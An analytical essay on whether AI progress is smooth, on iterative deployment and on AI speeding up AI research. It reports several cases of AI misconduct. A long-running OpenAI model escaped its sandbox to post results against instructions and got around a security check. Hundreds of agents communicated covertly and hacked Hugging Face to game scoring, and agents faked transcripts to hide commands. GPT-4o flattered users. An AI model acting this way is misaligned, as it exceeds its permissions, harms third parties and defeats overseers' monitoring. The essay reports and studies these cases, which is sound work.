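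### The evidence that progress has been smooth

Part of Google DeepMind's evidence for continuous progress comes from how large research fields behave. Companies spend billions of dollars a year on AI and employ thousands of researchers, who divide the work into many smaller problems. If progress requires solving all of them, a breakthrough on one leaves the others as bottlenecks. If one solution can substitute for another, total progress is the sum of many partly independent contributions, so a jump in any one of them makes less difference. Researchers also look for the easy gains first. Grace's conclusion that large jumps are uncommon is consistent with this argument, although Shah and colleagues admit that a big enough change in how people build AI might not follow the historical pattern.

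Broad tests of language models give similar results. Shah and colleagues cite Gadre and colleagues, who predicted a model's average error across 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using a twentieth of the compute needed to train the model. Ruan and colleagues found that a single underlying factor, something like general competence, rose smoothly as compute increased about 100,000-fold. Owen's forecasts were less accurate. Over a tenfold increase in compute, they could miss by up to 20 percentage points, so a model forecast to score 60% might score 80%. A developer could plan a product around a forecast like that, but it would be much less useful for deciding whether the next model will be able to guide a novice through making a pathogen.

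Progress on individual tasks is less smooth. Researchers use the term "emergence" for abilities that are missing in small models and appear in larger ones. On most tasks where they have reported it, scores jumped by no more than 50 percentage points. Shah and colleagues searched for jumps from random guessing to scores above 90% and found only a few. GPT-3 made one on a set of mathematical word problems, and GPT-4 made one on a test designed to be awkward for language models. Both jumps came with a roughly tenfold or larger increase in training compute, so models of intermediate size might have shown the ability developing gradually.

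Some apparent jumps come from how researchers score tests. Suppose a correct answer is ten words long and the model gets credit only if every word is right. A model that gets each word right 80% of the time will produce a perfect answer about 11% of the time. At 90% per word, the score rises to 35%, and at 99% it reaches 90%. The score rises sharply even though the underlying skill improves steadily. Schaeffer and colleagues found that most reported cases of emergence in one large collection of tests used scoring methods that have this kind of effect, and that the curves became smoother when they gave partial credit.

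However, the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters. A ten-step cyberattack fails if any step fails, so an attacker's success rate rises just as abruptly. Shah and colleagues concede this and add that researchers may choose the smooth measure only after seeing the jump on the natural one, which would make the smooth measure useless as a warning.

They also point out a gap in the studies, most of which vary a model's size while holding everything around it fixed. Developers and users keep finding better ways to prompt models and connect them to tools, often at little cost. If an outsider discovered a method that greatly improved a model already in public use, millions of people could suddenly have access to abilities that nobody had tested for safety, even though the model itself had not changed.

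Shah and colleagues call the evidence for their assumption "relatively robust". That seems fair for general ability measured against compute. The evidence is much weaker for particular dangerous abilities, and it is not evidence about how much time anyone will have.

### A smooth curve with a growing backlog

Safeguards can fall behind even perfectly regular progress if they take too long to build. Suppose that AI capability doubles every 6 months, and that each doubling requires developers to rebuild their safeguards, which takes 9 months. One team does the rebuilds one after another and, because it can predict each doubling, starts the first one immediately. Four doublings take 24 months and four rebuilds take 36, so the safeguards for the fourth doubling are 12 months late.

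Now suppose the team can't foresee what the next system will need, and has to wait for each doubling before starting the matching rebuild.

| Doubling | System arrives | Safeguards ready, with foresight | Months late | Safeguards ready, without foresight | Months late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Month 6 | Month 9 | 3 | Month 15 | 9 |
| Second | Month 12 | Month 18 | 6 | Month 24 | 12 |
| Third | Month 18 | Month 27 | 9 | Month 33 | 15 |
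| Fourth | Month 24 | Month 36 | 12 | Month 42 | 18 |

Foresight saves the team 6 months, but with or without it, the team falls another 3 months behind with every doubling. At month 24, the newest system is four times as capable as the last one the team finished safeguards for.

The developer could hire a second team. If both teams could predict two doublings ahead, they could share the work and soon have safeguards ready on time. If they had to wait for each system to arrive, the backlog would stop growing, but every set of safeguards would still be 9 months late. So predictability helps a developer much more when it has enough people to act on it.

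The other remedies are to speed up the rebuilding or slow down the doublings. Shah and colleagues favor having AI do more of the safety work. They argue that a leap that is sudden in calendar time would look less sudden if measured by how much thinking people and machines had done to prepare for it. In the example, the backlog would stop growing if AI cut each rebuild from 9 months to 6. This might work for software safeguards, but it would help less when a parliament has to pass a law or a hospital has to retrain its staff.

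Taken literally, a gradual transition would mean slowing down. In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, a 2023 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander wrote that OpenAI would have to release one system, wait until society had fully adapted and alignment researchers had learned everything they could from it, and only then release another. Instead, he noted, OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, helped Microsoft launch a chatbot the following February, and planned to announce GPT-4 within a few months. In Alexander's view, OpenAI was gradual only in the sense that it wasn't doing lots of research in secret and then releasing the results all at once. Few technologies have ever met the standard of full adaptation, but a company could fall well short of it and still go slower than OpenAI did.

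### Sharp thresholds on smooth curves

Old safeguards may stop working rather suddenly, as well as go out of date. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* (2025), Mowshowitz agrees with OpenAI that AI won't go instantly from useless to improving itself. But he expects what he calls phase changes, points at which existing precautions fail or no longer match the new threats.

Suppose a company has an engineer read an AI system's work to check it. This works while the engineer can follow the reasoning. The system improves slightly with each version, and at some point the engineer starts approving work that only looks right, even though there was no sudden jump in capability. The company might not find out for some time, because all it sees is the engineer approving the work.

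Mowshowitz thinks the most important phase changes are still to come. He also thinks a safeguard may well fail at about the time its failure becomes much more dangerous, because greater capability causes both. He draws on "O-ring" arguments, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, in which one weak part limits the value of the whole. If AI can do nine steps of a ten-step job in minutes but a person needs a day for the last one, the job takes a day. A small gain in ability that lets AI do the last step as well cuts the job to minutes and removes the need for a human supervisor.

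Mowshowitz believes that phase changes have already happened, and offers GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, the reasoning model o1 and the research tool Deep Research as plausible examples. The list is based on how the releases felt to someone following them closely. It is compatible with the smooth curves that Shah and colleagues cite, because those curves track average test scores, while Mowshowitz is interested in what people could newly do with the systems.

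Shah and colleagues also take thresholds seriously and consider them the most compelling argument for future jumps, since a certain level of coherent reasoning might unlock many abilities at once. They note that asking a model to reason step by step helps only above a certain size. But they found that overall performance with this method still improved smoothly, because the threshold was the size at which step-by-step reasoning began to outperform prompting without it. They add that jumps are rare in technology even though thresholds are common, so they expect thresholds to have minimal effect. This is a decent argument about capability, but it doesn't cover the engineer who can no longer follow the work, because that threshold is the limit of what the engineer can understand.

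The best defense of OpenAI and Google DeepMind is that predictable progress lets developers plan. A developer that expects a model to reach a dangerous ability in a year can strengthen its security this year. If progress came in sudden leaps, it would have to prepare for every danger at once or risk being unprepared. People who want developers to stop before a dangerous threshold also need progress to be predictable, because developers have to know when they are getting close to it.

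Shah and colleagues cite estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year, and that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. Together, these amount to roughly an elevenfold increase each year. At those rates, a forecast that works over one tenfold step would give about a year's warning, which is enough time for one nine-month rebuild, though Owen's results suggest the forecast could be off by 20 points by the end of that year. If automated research speeds up the growth of inputs, the same forecast will cover less time.

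A developer also needs to know at what level a capability becomes dangerous, not just when it will arrive. Mowshowitz warns that on an exponential curve, a company that waits for visible harm to avoid reacting "too early" will inevitably react too late.

### Altman's argument for starting early

OpenAI had another reason for thinking that rapid development could produce a slower takeoff. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, Altman sorted possible futures by whether AGI comes soon or late and whether the takeoff that follows is slow or fast. He wrote that many at OpenAI thought the safest combination was AGI soon and a slow takeoff. They thought an early arrival would make it easier for developers to coordinate and would probably lead to a slower takeoff because there would be less of a "compute overhang". A compute overhang is a surplus of computing power that advanced AI can use as soon as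 someone discovers how to build it.

Suppose that running one copy of an AGI would take all of the world's suitable chips today, and that the number of chips doubles every year. If someone builds the AGI now, there will be enough chips for one copy this year and two next year. If the same discovery comes ten years later, there will be enough for about a thousand copies on the first day. People would then have to deal with all of them without having had any practice with just one.

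Alexander tried to reconstruct the fuller reasoning behind this, including algorithms as well as chips. In his version, people can probably cope with an AI with an IQ of 200 but perhaps not one with an IQ of 1,000, so they should want as long as possible between the two. If researchers have already found the easy improvements to algorithms, the next step requires enormous computers, which are slow to build and hard to hide. Otherwise, the first AI might find those improvements itself and reach 1,000 without anyone noticing. On this view, doing a lot of AI research now lets people find the easy improvements while AI is still too weak to exploit them.

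Alexander doubted that the trade was good. Racing ahead leaves alignment researchers less time to prepare. The forecasting site Metaculus had recently moved its estimate for superintelligence from about 2043 to 2031, which would leave researchers 8 years instead of 20, though Alexander suspected that the forecasters had overreacted. The argument works only if a little extra time near the end is worth a great deal of time now, and researchers told Alexander that existing systems already gave them as much work as they could handle. The plan also depends on companies starting to behave responsibly when the stakes rise, and on governments responding sensibly to a crisis.

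Alexander also pointed out that rivals had repeatedly caught up with whoever was ahead, so racing "moved everyone forward together". This is a good reply to a company that hopes to build a lead now and use it for safety later. It matters less for the compute argument, which would work just as well if all the companies were level, as long as there were no surplus of chips.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, attacked the argument more directly on the website for their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?* argues that a surplus can appear even when every chip is busy. An AI that needs a large share of the world's computing power might discover better algorithms and chip designs, so that the same resources could soon run a thousand smarter-than-human AIs at enormous speed. Yudkowsky and Soares think there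 is plenty of room for such gains, because a modern data center uses as much electricity as a small city, while a person uses about as much as a large light bulb. Training may also take far more hardware than running the finished system, in which case the end of training would free the hardware to run many copies.

They also draw a comparison with evolution. The change from chimpanzee-level to human-level intelligence was gradual from humanity's point of view but quick by evolutionary standards, and industrialization was quicker still. Neither gave other animals enough time to adapt meaningfully. AI may not follow the same course, but the comparison shows that a change can seem gradual to those driving it and sudden to everyone else. This is a problem for a developer that judges the pace from inside its own laboratory.

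Even if earlier AI did make takeoff slower, Yudkowsky and Soares don't believe that would solve the main problem. They argue that developers don't know how to make an AI that robustly cares about what they want, and won't learn how simply by building each AI as soon as possible. That claim goes too far if it means developers learn nothing about alignment from early systems. But Altman's argument works only if developers learn enough in the extra time between systems to make up for the time lost beforehand, and *Planning for AGI and beyond* doesn't estimate either.

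Yudkowsky and Soares also consider it revealing that Altman, after arguing that a surplus of computing power was dangerous, rushed to build far more computing power. One possible defense is that new chips don't create a surplus if developers immediately use them for the best available AI. However, an improved system could take over those chips as soon as it was ready, so keeping chips in use gives much less protection than limiting their supply. Altman's behavior doesn't refute his 2023 argument, but it does suggest that the argument did not determine OpenAI's plans.

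The worry about a surplus returned in 2026 as an objection to slowing down. Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* discusses *AI 2040*, a scenario that includes a plan for restraining AI development, and reports that the researcher Tom Davidson raised the "dry tinder" problem. If chips accumulate while an agreement holds back the software, the eventual takeoff could be faster than it would have been without the agreement. *AI 2040* responds partly with mutually assured compute destruction, named by analogy with nuclear deterrence. A slowdown that limited chip production as well as model training would leave a smaller surplus.

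## The case for learning from released systems

Iterative deployment means releasing successive AI systems and using the lessons from each to make the next one safer. OpenAI, its best-known advocate, argued in its 2025 statement that developers can't foresee every problem from theory or laboratory experiments, so they have to test systems in the real world.

The argument needs progress to be continuous, and it has five more specific premises:

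- The next system will resemble the present one, so lessons will carry over.
- Dangerous failures will show up first in a milder form.
- Release will reveal problems that internal testing misses.
- The developer will have time to apply each lesson before the next system arrives.
- The developer will be able to undo its mistakes.

The case for learning from released systems assumes that a developer can withdraw a system after releasing it. That assumption can hold for years and then fail, so a developer might learn a great deal from nine releases and still be unable to withdraw the tenth.

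### GPT-2 and the resemblance between systems

OpenAI's release of GPT-2 in 2019 fits the argument well. The model could write a few coherent paragraphs, and OpenAI feared that people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media. It therefore published the model in four sizes over nine months, ranging from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, explained that findings from the smaller versions would guide decisions about the larger ones. Because all four were versions of one model, OpenAI could reasonably expect lessons from the smaller ones to apply to the larger ones.

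OpenAI used the nine months to study misuse. Researchers at Cornell University studied how easily machine-written text fools people, and a center at the Middlebury Institute studied how terrorists and extremists might use the model. OpenAI monitored forums where people organize disinformation and hate campaigns. It saw some talk of misuse, mostly from people with little technical skill, but no significant attempts. Solaiman and colleagues cautioned that state-backed groups are much harder to observe, so the monitoring was weaker evidence about them than about amateurs.

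Miles Brundage, a co-author of the 2019 report and OpenAI's former head of policy research, rejected OpenAI's later account, which linked its caution over GPT-2 to an expectation that AGI would arrive suddenly. He said that none of the caution came from that expectation and that the release was entirely consistent with iterative deployment (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). The 2019 report supports him. It gives misuse as the reason for holding back the larger versions, and its plan to learn from small models before releasing bigger ones amounts to iterative deployment, though it doesn't use that term.

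Brundage was more worried about what OpenAI would do next. He thought the new account put the burden of proof on people with concerns, who would need "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" before they could act, and that OpenAI would otherwise keep releasing systems. Mowshowitz similarly argues that the fears about GPT-2 look silly only in hindsight, because nobody knew beforehand what people would do with it.

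Mowshowitz expects a company that waits for visible harm to act too late. For example, if each release can harm ten times as many people as the last and a safeguard takes two releases to build, a company that starts building when a release has harmed 100 people will finish when the current one can harm 10,000. Mowshowitz supports iterative deployment at the current margin, with proper precautions, but only if developers also use it to work out when to stop.

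Later systems have differed from each other more than the four versions of GPT-2 did. Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance institute at Oxford, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best with very frequent releases and minor changes between them. He wasn't convinced that OpenAI's systems would change so little from one release to the next.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that can work by itself for very long periods and that disproved a well-known conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Earlier models stopped when they reached the limits of their sandbox, the sealed environment in which they run, but this one often kept trying. Although OpenAI had told it to report a certain result only on an internal chat service, it spent an hour finding a way out of the sandbox and posted the result publicly. On another task,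 it deliberately got around a security check through steps that could each look acceptable.

OpenAI's tests before deployment had not shown this behavior. The company noticed it during limited, monitored use by its own staff, and paused access. It then wrote new tests based on the failures, trained the model to remember its instructions for longer, and added a monitor that follows a whole run and can stop it. When OpenAI replayed some earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behavior, and the company judged everything they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access. OpenAI learned quickly from this model, but the good behavior of earlier models had been a poor guide to how this one would behave.

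Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, doubts that developers learned much about alignment from early systems. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people much, so using them to study alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models, however, are an "almost endless gold mine". Amodei was explaining why a pause would have achieved little in 2023, but the comparison also weakens OpenAI's case for its early releases. OpenAI learned about misuse and public reactions to AI from those releases, but probably learned much less about how a capable agent might escape control.

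### Warnings from milder failures

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. The models were supposed to have no internet access, but they got out and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No human had told them to do this. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls it a "warning shot".

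METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had communicated without permission. Each agent was a separate run of a model working on its own task, and OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Before METR's review, people had believed that only one or two agents were responsible, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

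Many of the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had tasks that were unintentionally impossible. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, so that they could fool the scoring. The hacking did not raise their scores, because they could already produce the right answers by cheating and were wrong to expect the scorer to check how they had got them.

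METR's investigation had limits. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They had to rely heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to analyze more than a thousand very long transcripts. OpenAI chose the period they examined and could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says the report notes any removal important to its conclusions. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, adds that they did not assess how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. The report is therefore good evidence of what the agents under investigation did, but not that OpenAI has fixed the problem.

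The incident supports the premise that dangerous failures appear first in a milder form. It hurt nobody and did little economic damage, and even milder cases came before it. Cheating of this kind goes back at least a decade, to a game-playing AI that circled a boat-racing course collecting targets instead of finishing the race. The Decoder reported that METR had already documented dozens of cases across all the major AI companies in which agents acted against their developers' or users' intentions.

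Amodei saw the attack as a small version of a possible catastrophe. Equally misaligned but more capable agents could do far more damage, and he worried that within 6 to 12 months a group of them might be able to take over the entire internet. On that estimate, the warning came in time, but perhaps only months before such a takeover became possible. He added that every frontier developer should act as if the incident had happened to it.

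Pachocki focused more on why the agents' training had failed. The agents followed a rule against manipulating people but broke into other organizations' computers, which also violated the spirit of the values OpenAI had taught them. Pachocki blamed poor generalization, meaning that a model can behave well in the situations covered in training and still behave badly in new ones. He concluded that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up at full speed for much longer.

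Pachocki's reading is harder to reconcile with iterative deployment, because it implies that a model's good behavior in a released product is weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. OpenAI's own figures also suggest this. When the company repeated the hacking test with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold, so people using the product might never have seen this warning sign.

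Developers also can't learn from a warning sign if the system can hide it. METR found that agents had learned to run one command while making the transcript show another, and that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained such fakes. These were small experiments, and Greenblatt reports that the agents rarely seemed to want to deceive people. But Pachocki says that OpenAI is becoming less able to rely on its models' written reasoning, which it and METR used to reconstruct much of the incident.

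### The flattering update

OpenAI's April 2025 update of GPT-4o shows how release can expose a problem that testing missed. GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT, and the update made it sycophantic. It flattered people, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI explains in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had combined several changes that each looked beneficial. One rewarded the model for the kinds of answers users had marked with a thumbs-up, and people often like being agreed with. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main training signal that had kept flattery under control.

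OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and decided to release it. The company finished the release on a Friday, realized by Sunday that something was wrong, and began restoring an earlier version on Monday. It later promised to test for sycophancy, to listen more to its testers and to let behavior problems block a launch.

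OpenAI found the fault within days and changed its procedures, which could be called a success for iterative deployment, but it could have found the fault earlier. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), which drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reported that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had specifically objected to the flattery. OpenAI gave more weight to the usage figures, because people in the trial were more likely to come back every day. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that it was concerning to see OpenAI release a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it".

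The public release also failed to reveal the most serious harm quickly. Users complained about the flattery at once because it was obvious and ridiculous, but a person who is losing touch with reality may not complain at all. In March, Altman and other leaders had received puzzling emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else ever had, but OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises while talking with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. These cases do not prove that the chatbot caused the crises, and the April update was in use for only a few days. But they suggest that a company with hundreds of millions of users can still miss a problem it isn't looking for.

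Some harms are nevertheless too rare to find before release. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of its users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A trial with 1,000 typical users would probably include one such person or none, so it could reveal almost nothing about how the model affects them. This is the best argument for learning from widespread use, but it is an uncomfortable one, because the evidence becomes clear only after many vulnerable people have used the system. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, told Nolan that OpenAI's approach was "reckless experimenting on the public".

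A developer can expose fewer people by widening access in steps. This is one current meaning of "staged release". *Staged release*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, observes that the term has become vaguer since GPT-2, when it meant releasing a weaker version before the full one. OpenAI has said that it may limit riskier future models to trusted users, or test them only in secure settings. Limited access can work, since a small group of employees was enough to expose failures in the long-running model that the tests had missed.

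### Time to act, and whether a release can be undone

The time needed to apply a lesson varies widely. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) estimates that substantial research on a system's social effects usually takes weeks or months, and sometimes years. OpenAI withdrew the flattering update within days but did not have a default model that pushed back against delusions until August, more than three months later.

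OpenAI had about six weeks of warning before the Hugging Face attack. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the unauthorized message board and agents reaching the internet when they should not have. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. The security team closed some of the holes and let the tests resume, but the leaders who handled the outage did not know about the message board or understand its significance. The attack began within days. OpenAI had enough time to act on the warning, but the people who had seen it were not the ones who could have stopped the tests.

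OpenAI was also already monitoring the written reasoning of most of its internal coding agents, but not that of the agents in the hacking tests. It says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI improved its monitoring with hindsight. Still, a company can learn a lesson in one part of its work and fail to apply it in another. OpenAI published its reassuring report on the long-running model on July 20, the same day it linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face.

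Releasing a system may also leave less time before the next one. Mowshowitz argues that ChatGPT mattered mostly because it set off a huge increase in spending on AI and helped turn OpenAI into a product company. Rivals can also learn from a released model by studying its answers. Having a product also puts pressure on its developer, as OpenAI's later behavior shows. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

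A developer can switch off a released model that runs on its own computers. Mowshowitz thinks this justifies releasing such models more aggressively than models whose weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, anyone can download. With GPT-2, OpenAI could withhold the next version but could not recall the versions people had already downloaded, so Mowshowitz is only partly right to describe it as a case in which OpenAI tested its fears while it could still turn the model off. Even withholding a version didn't give OpenAI full control, because students reproduced GPT-2 independently and one group published a similar model.

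A developer can lose control of a model even when it plans a staged release. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on its own computers and planned to publish the weights later. Someone leaked them 12 days after the launch.

Switching off a hosted model does not undo everything it has done. When OpenAI's long-running model posted its result publicly, the company quickly took the post down, but other researchers had already copied the method. The result was a harmless improvement in training small language models, but if it had been a way to make a weapon, taking down the post would have achieved very little.

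A company may also choose to undo only part of a mistake. The version of GPT-4o that OpenAI restored in April 2025 was also too flattering, as Altman acknowledged soon afterwards. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. The rollback took about a day, but for months afterwards people kept using a model that OpenAI knew was sycophantic.

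### Learning behind closed doors

OpenAI argues that releasing systems helps the developer learn how they fail and helps society learn to live with them. If a company uses a model heavily before releasing it, only the company learns from that use. Suppose a company finishes a new system every six months and uses each one internally for six months before release. On the day the public gets one system, the company's staff start using the next. Society is always one system behind, and if progress speeds up, the six-month delay represents a growing gap in capability.

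Neither the long-running model nor the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was available to the public when it misbehaved. OpenAI announced the long-running model's mathematical result in May 2026 and described its unwanted behavior two months later. OpenAI had anticipated something like this in 2025, when it wrote that it might one day release things an AI had developed instead of the AI itself. Withholding a dangerous system could be a sensible precaution, but people who see only a model's achievements cannot adapt to its faults and have to rely on the developer to report them. Some facts about the attack remained undisclosed even after the reports of August 2026, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

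Keeping a model inside the company does not necessarily keep other people safe. OpenAI used fewer safeguards in its hacking tests than in its products because it wanted to see what the models could do. Hugging Face's systems were attacked even though it was not a customer testing a new product. A rule that applies only when a company releases a model would have taken effect too late to prevent the attack.

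Safe Superintelligence (SSI) planned to take private development much further. At its launch in 2024, SSI called itself the first "straight-shot" laboratory, with safe superintelligence as its only product. It would advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead, without distraction from product cycles or short-term commercial pressure. 凤凰网's *Ilya新模型要来了* (2026), a Chinese news report, noted that the company had published no research in two years and that its website had long contained little more than a mission statement and job openings.

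SSI's plan avoids some of the problems that OpenAI has had. A company without users can't train on thumbs-up data or let daily usage figures outweigh its testers' judgment. It also encourages rivals less. However, SSI would have to find every serious fault through its own tests and internal use, and its first public release would be the most powerful system anyone had released. OpenAI's experience in 2026 also suggests that a laboratory can lose control of a system it never meant to release.

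Sutskever has since moved closer to OpenAI's position. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted by Marketing AI Institute, he said that "even in the straight shot scenario, you would still do a gradual release". Mowshowitz's summary, *On Dwarkesh Patel's Second Interview With Ilya Sutskever*, adds that SSI was considering an earlier product, partly because superintelligence might take a long time. In August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker said that SSI planned to release its first model that month, and Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that the company might be about to do so.

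Sutskever also expects a superintelligence to keep learning after release from the various roles it takes on in the world. This creates a difficulty for iterative deployment that GPT-2 did not. Evaluators could test such a system thoroughly on the day of its release and know much less about it after it had spent a year learning a job.

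## What developers say about AI speeding up AI research

Frontier developers often use their strongest models before releasing them, and they increasingly use these models to build the next one, which is a first step towards recursive self-improvement. This could take away the time a developer needs if it plans to learn from one system before building the next.

### How the loop works and where it slows down

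*Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI's report on how its researchers use AI, divides the work of building a model into six phases, following a scheme by the research group Epoch AI. The phases are deciding what to work on, designing the experiments, building the code and datasets, running the training and tests, analyzing the results, and communicating them.

Suppose a researcher suspects that a different mix of training data would help. An AI agent writes the code, starts 20 small training runs, watches them overnight for crashes and plots the results. In the morning the researcher picks the best mix for the next large model. That model is a little better at writing code and catching crashes, so the next 20 runs take less time to set up and fewer fail. Anthropic calls some improvements of this kind "compute multipliers" because they get more out of the same computing power. In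 a passage quoted by Willison (2026), the company writes that these multipliers stack and that Claude will eventually find them entirely by itself.

OpenAI's agents have taken over some phases of research much more than others. In January 2026 they mostly wrote code for research and infrastructure. By August researchers were using them more for every category of work, especially technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a tiny fraction of the agents' output. Researchers also seem to need less help from each other. One team has stopped holding office hours for people with broken experiments.

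People still slow AI research down wherever they have to choose or check something. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that review has become a bottleneck because its engineers, using AI, produce code faster than their colleagues can review it. The company cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit the speed of the whole. If AI does 90% of a project ten times as fast and people do the rest at their old speed, the project goes about 5.3 times as fast. Even if AI did its 90% instantly, the project would go at most 10 times as fast.

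Computing power is the other main limit, because researchers have to test their ideas and tests need chips. OpenAI saw signs of this in August, when it restricted work on Astra, its newest model, for security reasons. Within a week, the computing power for Astra-class experiments fell by 59%, but researchers put an amount equal to about 85% of the drop into experiments on other models. They evidently had many experiments waiting for chips.

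Anthropic expects that if AI research were fully automated, its pace would depend entirely on how much computing power was available and how quickly AI found more efficient ways to use it. People would mostly oversee and verify a "virtual lab". Automating the last tasks would speed up research far more than their share of the work suggests. In the Amdahl example, having AI do the last 10% of the project at ten times human speed would raise the overall speedup from 5.3 times to 10 times.

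### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI announced in September that it had met its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, Kahn (2026) explains that this system would choose its own research questions and need less supervision.

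Much of OpenAI's evidence is about how heavily its staff use agents. Median use in the research department rose 56-fold between November 2025 and June 2026, according to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*. By mid-August, the research organization was running agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. Kahn described this as more than three days of research output for each human day, but OpenAI was measuring running time, which includes time when agents make no progress.

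Spending, as a measure, has the same weakness. In August the median researcher used a little over $600 of AI a day at list prices. A second *Research acceleration* (2026) report, which OpenAI published in November, put the figure at $2,400. The heaviest users' bills reached $23,000 a day, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026).

Success rates are more informative. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures from the November report:

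| Time a person would need | Completed without human help, March 2026 | Completed without human help, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The averages combine very different results for different kinds of work. OpenAI estimated that agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

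These are estimates, because OpenAI has to guess how long each task would have taken a person and can't have people grade every session. For its September report, it used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded and left out sessions whose outcome was unclear. This could make the agents look better than they are if unclear outcomes are more often failures. The mix of tasks also changes. Researchers may give agents harder work as they come to trust them, which would hide some of the improvement, or may learn which tasks not to give them, which would exaggerate it.

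A 46% success rate also saves less than 46% of the time, because people have to check the agents' work. Suppose a team has 100 tasks that would each take a person three hours, or 300 hours in all. If agents attempt every task and people spend half an hour checking each attempt, the checking takes 50 hours. People then spend 162 hours on the 54 tasks the agents failed. The total is 212 hours, so the team is about 1.4 times as fast as before. OpenAI warned in September that research as a whole probably wouldn't speed up as much as its measures of agent use.

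### Anthropic's figures and an outside check

Anthropic's best-known figure is that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase. Anthropic says the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality.

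Kwa, a METR researcher giving a personal view, tried to infer from this figure how much more productive Anthropic's researchers had become. Readers of the post argued that if coding used to take half of everyone's time, and every project still needs as much other work as before, even instantaneous coding would at most double the number of projects, and with it the amount of code. An eightfold rise must mean that AI has sped up the other work too, or that people are writing code they wouldn't have bothered with before. Anthropic reports at least some code of the latter kind, including exploratory tools and long-postponed cleanup.

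Anthropic also asked 130 members of its research teams in March how much more they produced with its Mythos Preview model than they would without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though the company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May and found that a staff survey in the report provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because the sample was small and partly because people are bad at answering such questions.

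Claude does best when someone else has set the goal. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up code that trains a small AI model. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast, and by April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns that the speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so nobody should expect real training runs to become 52 times as fast.

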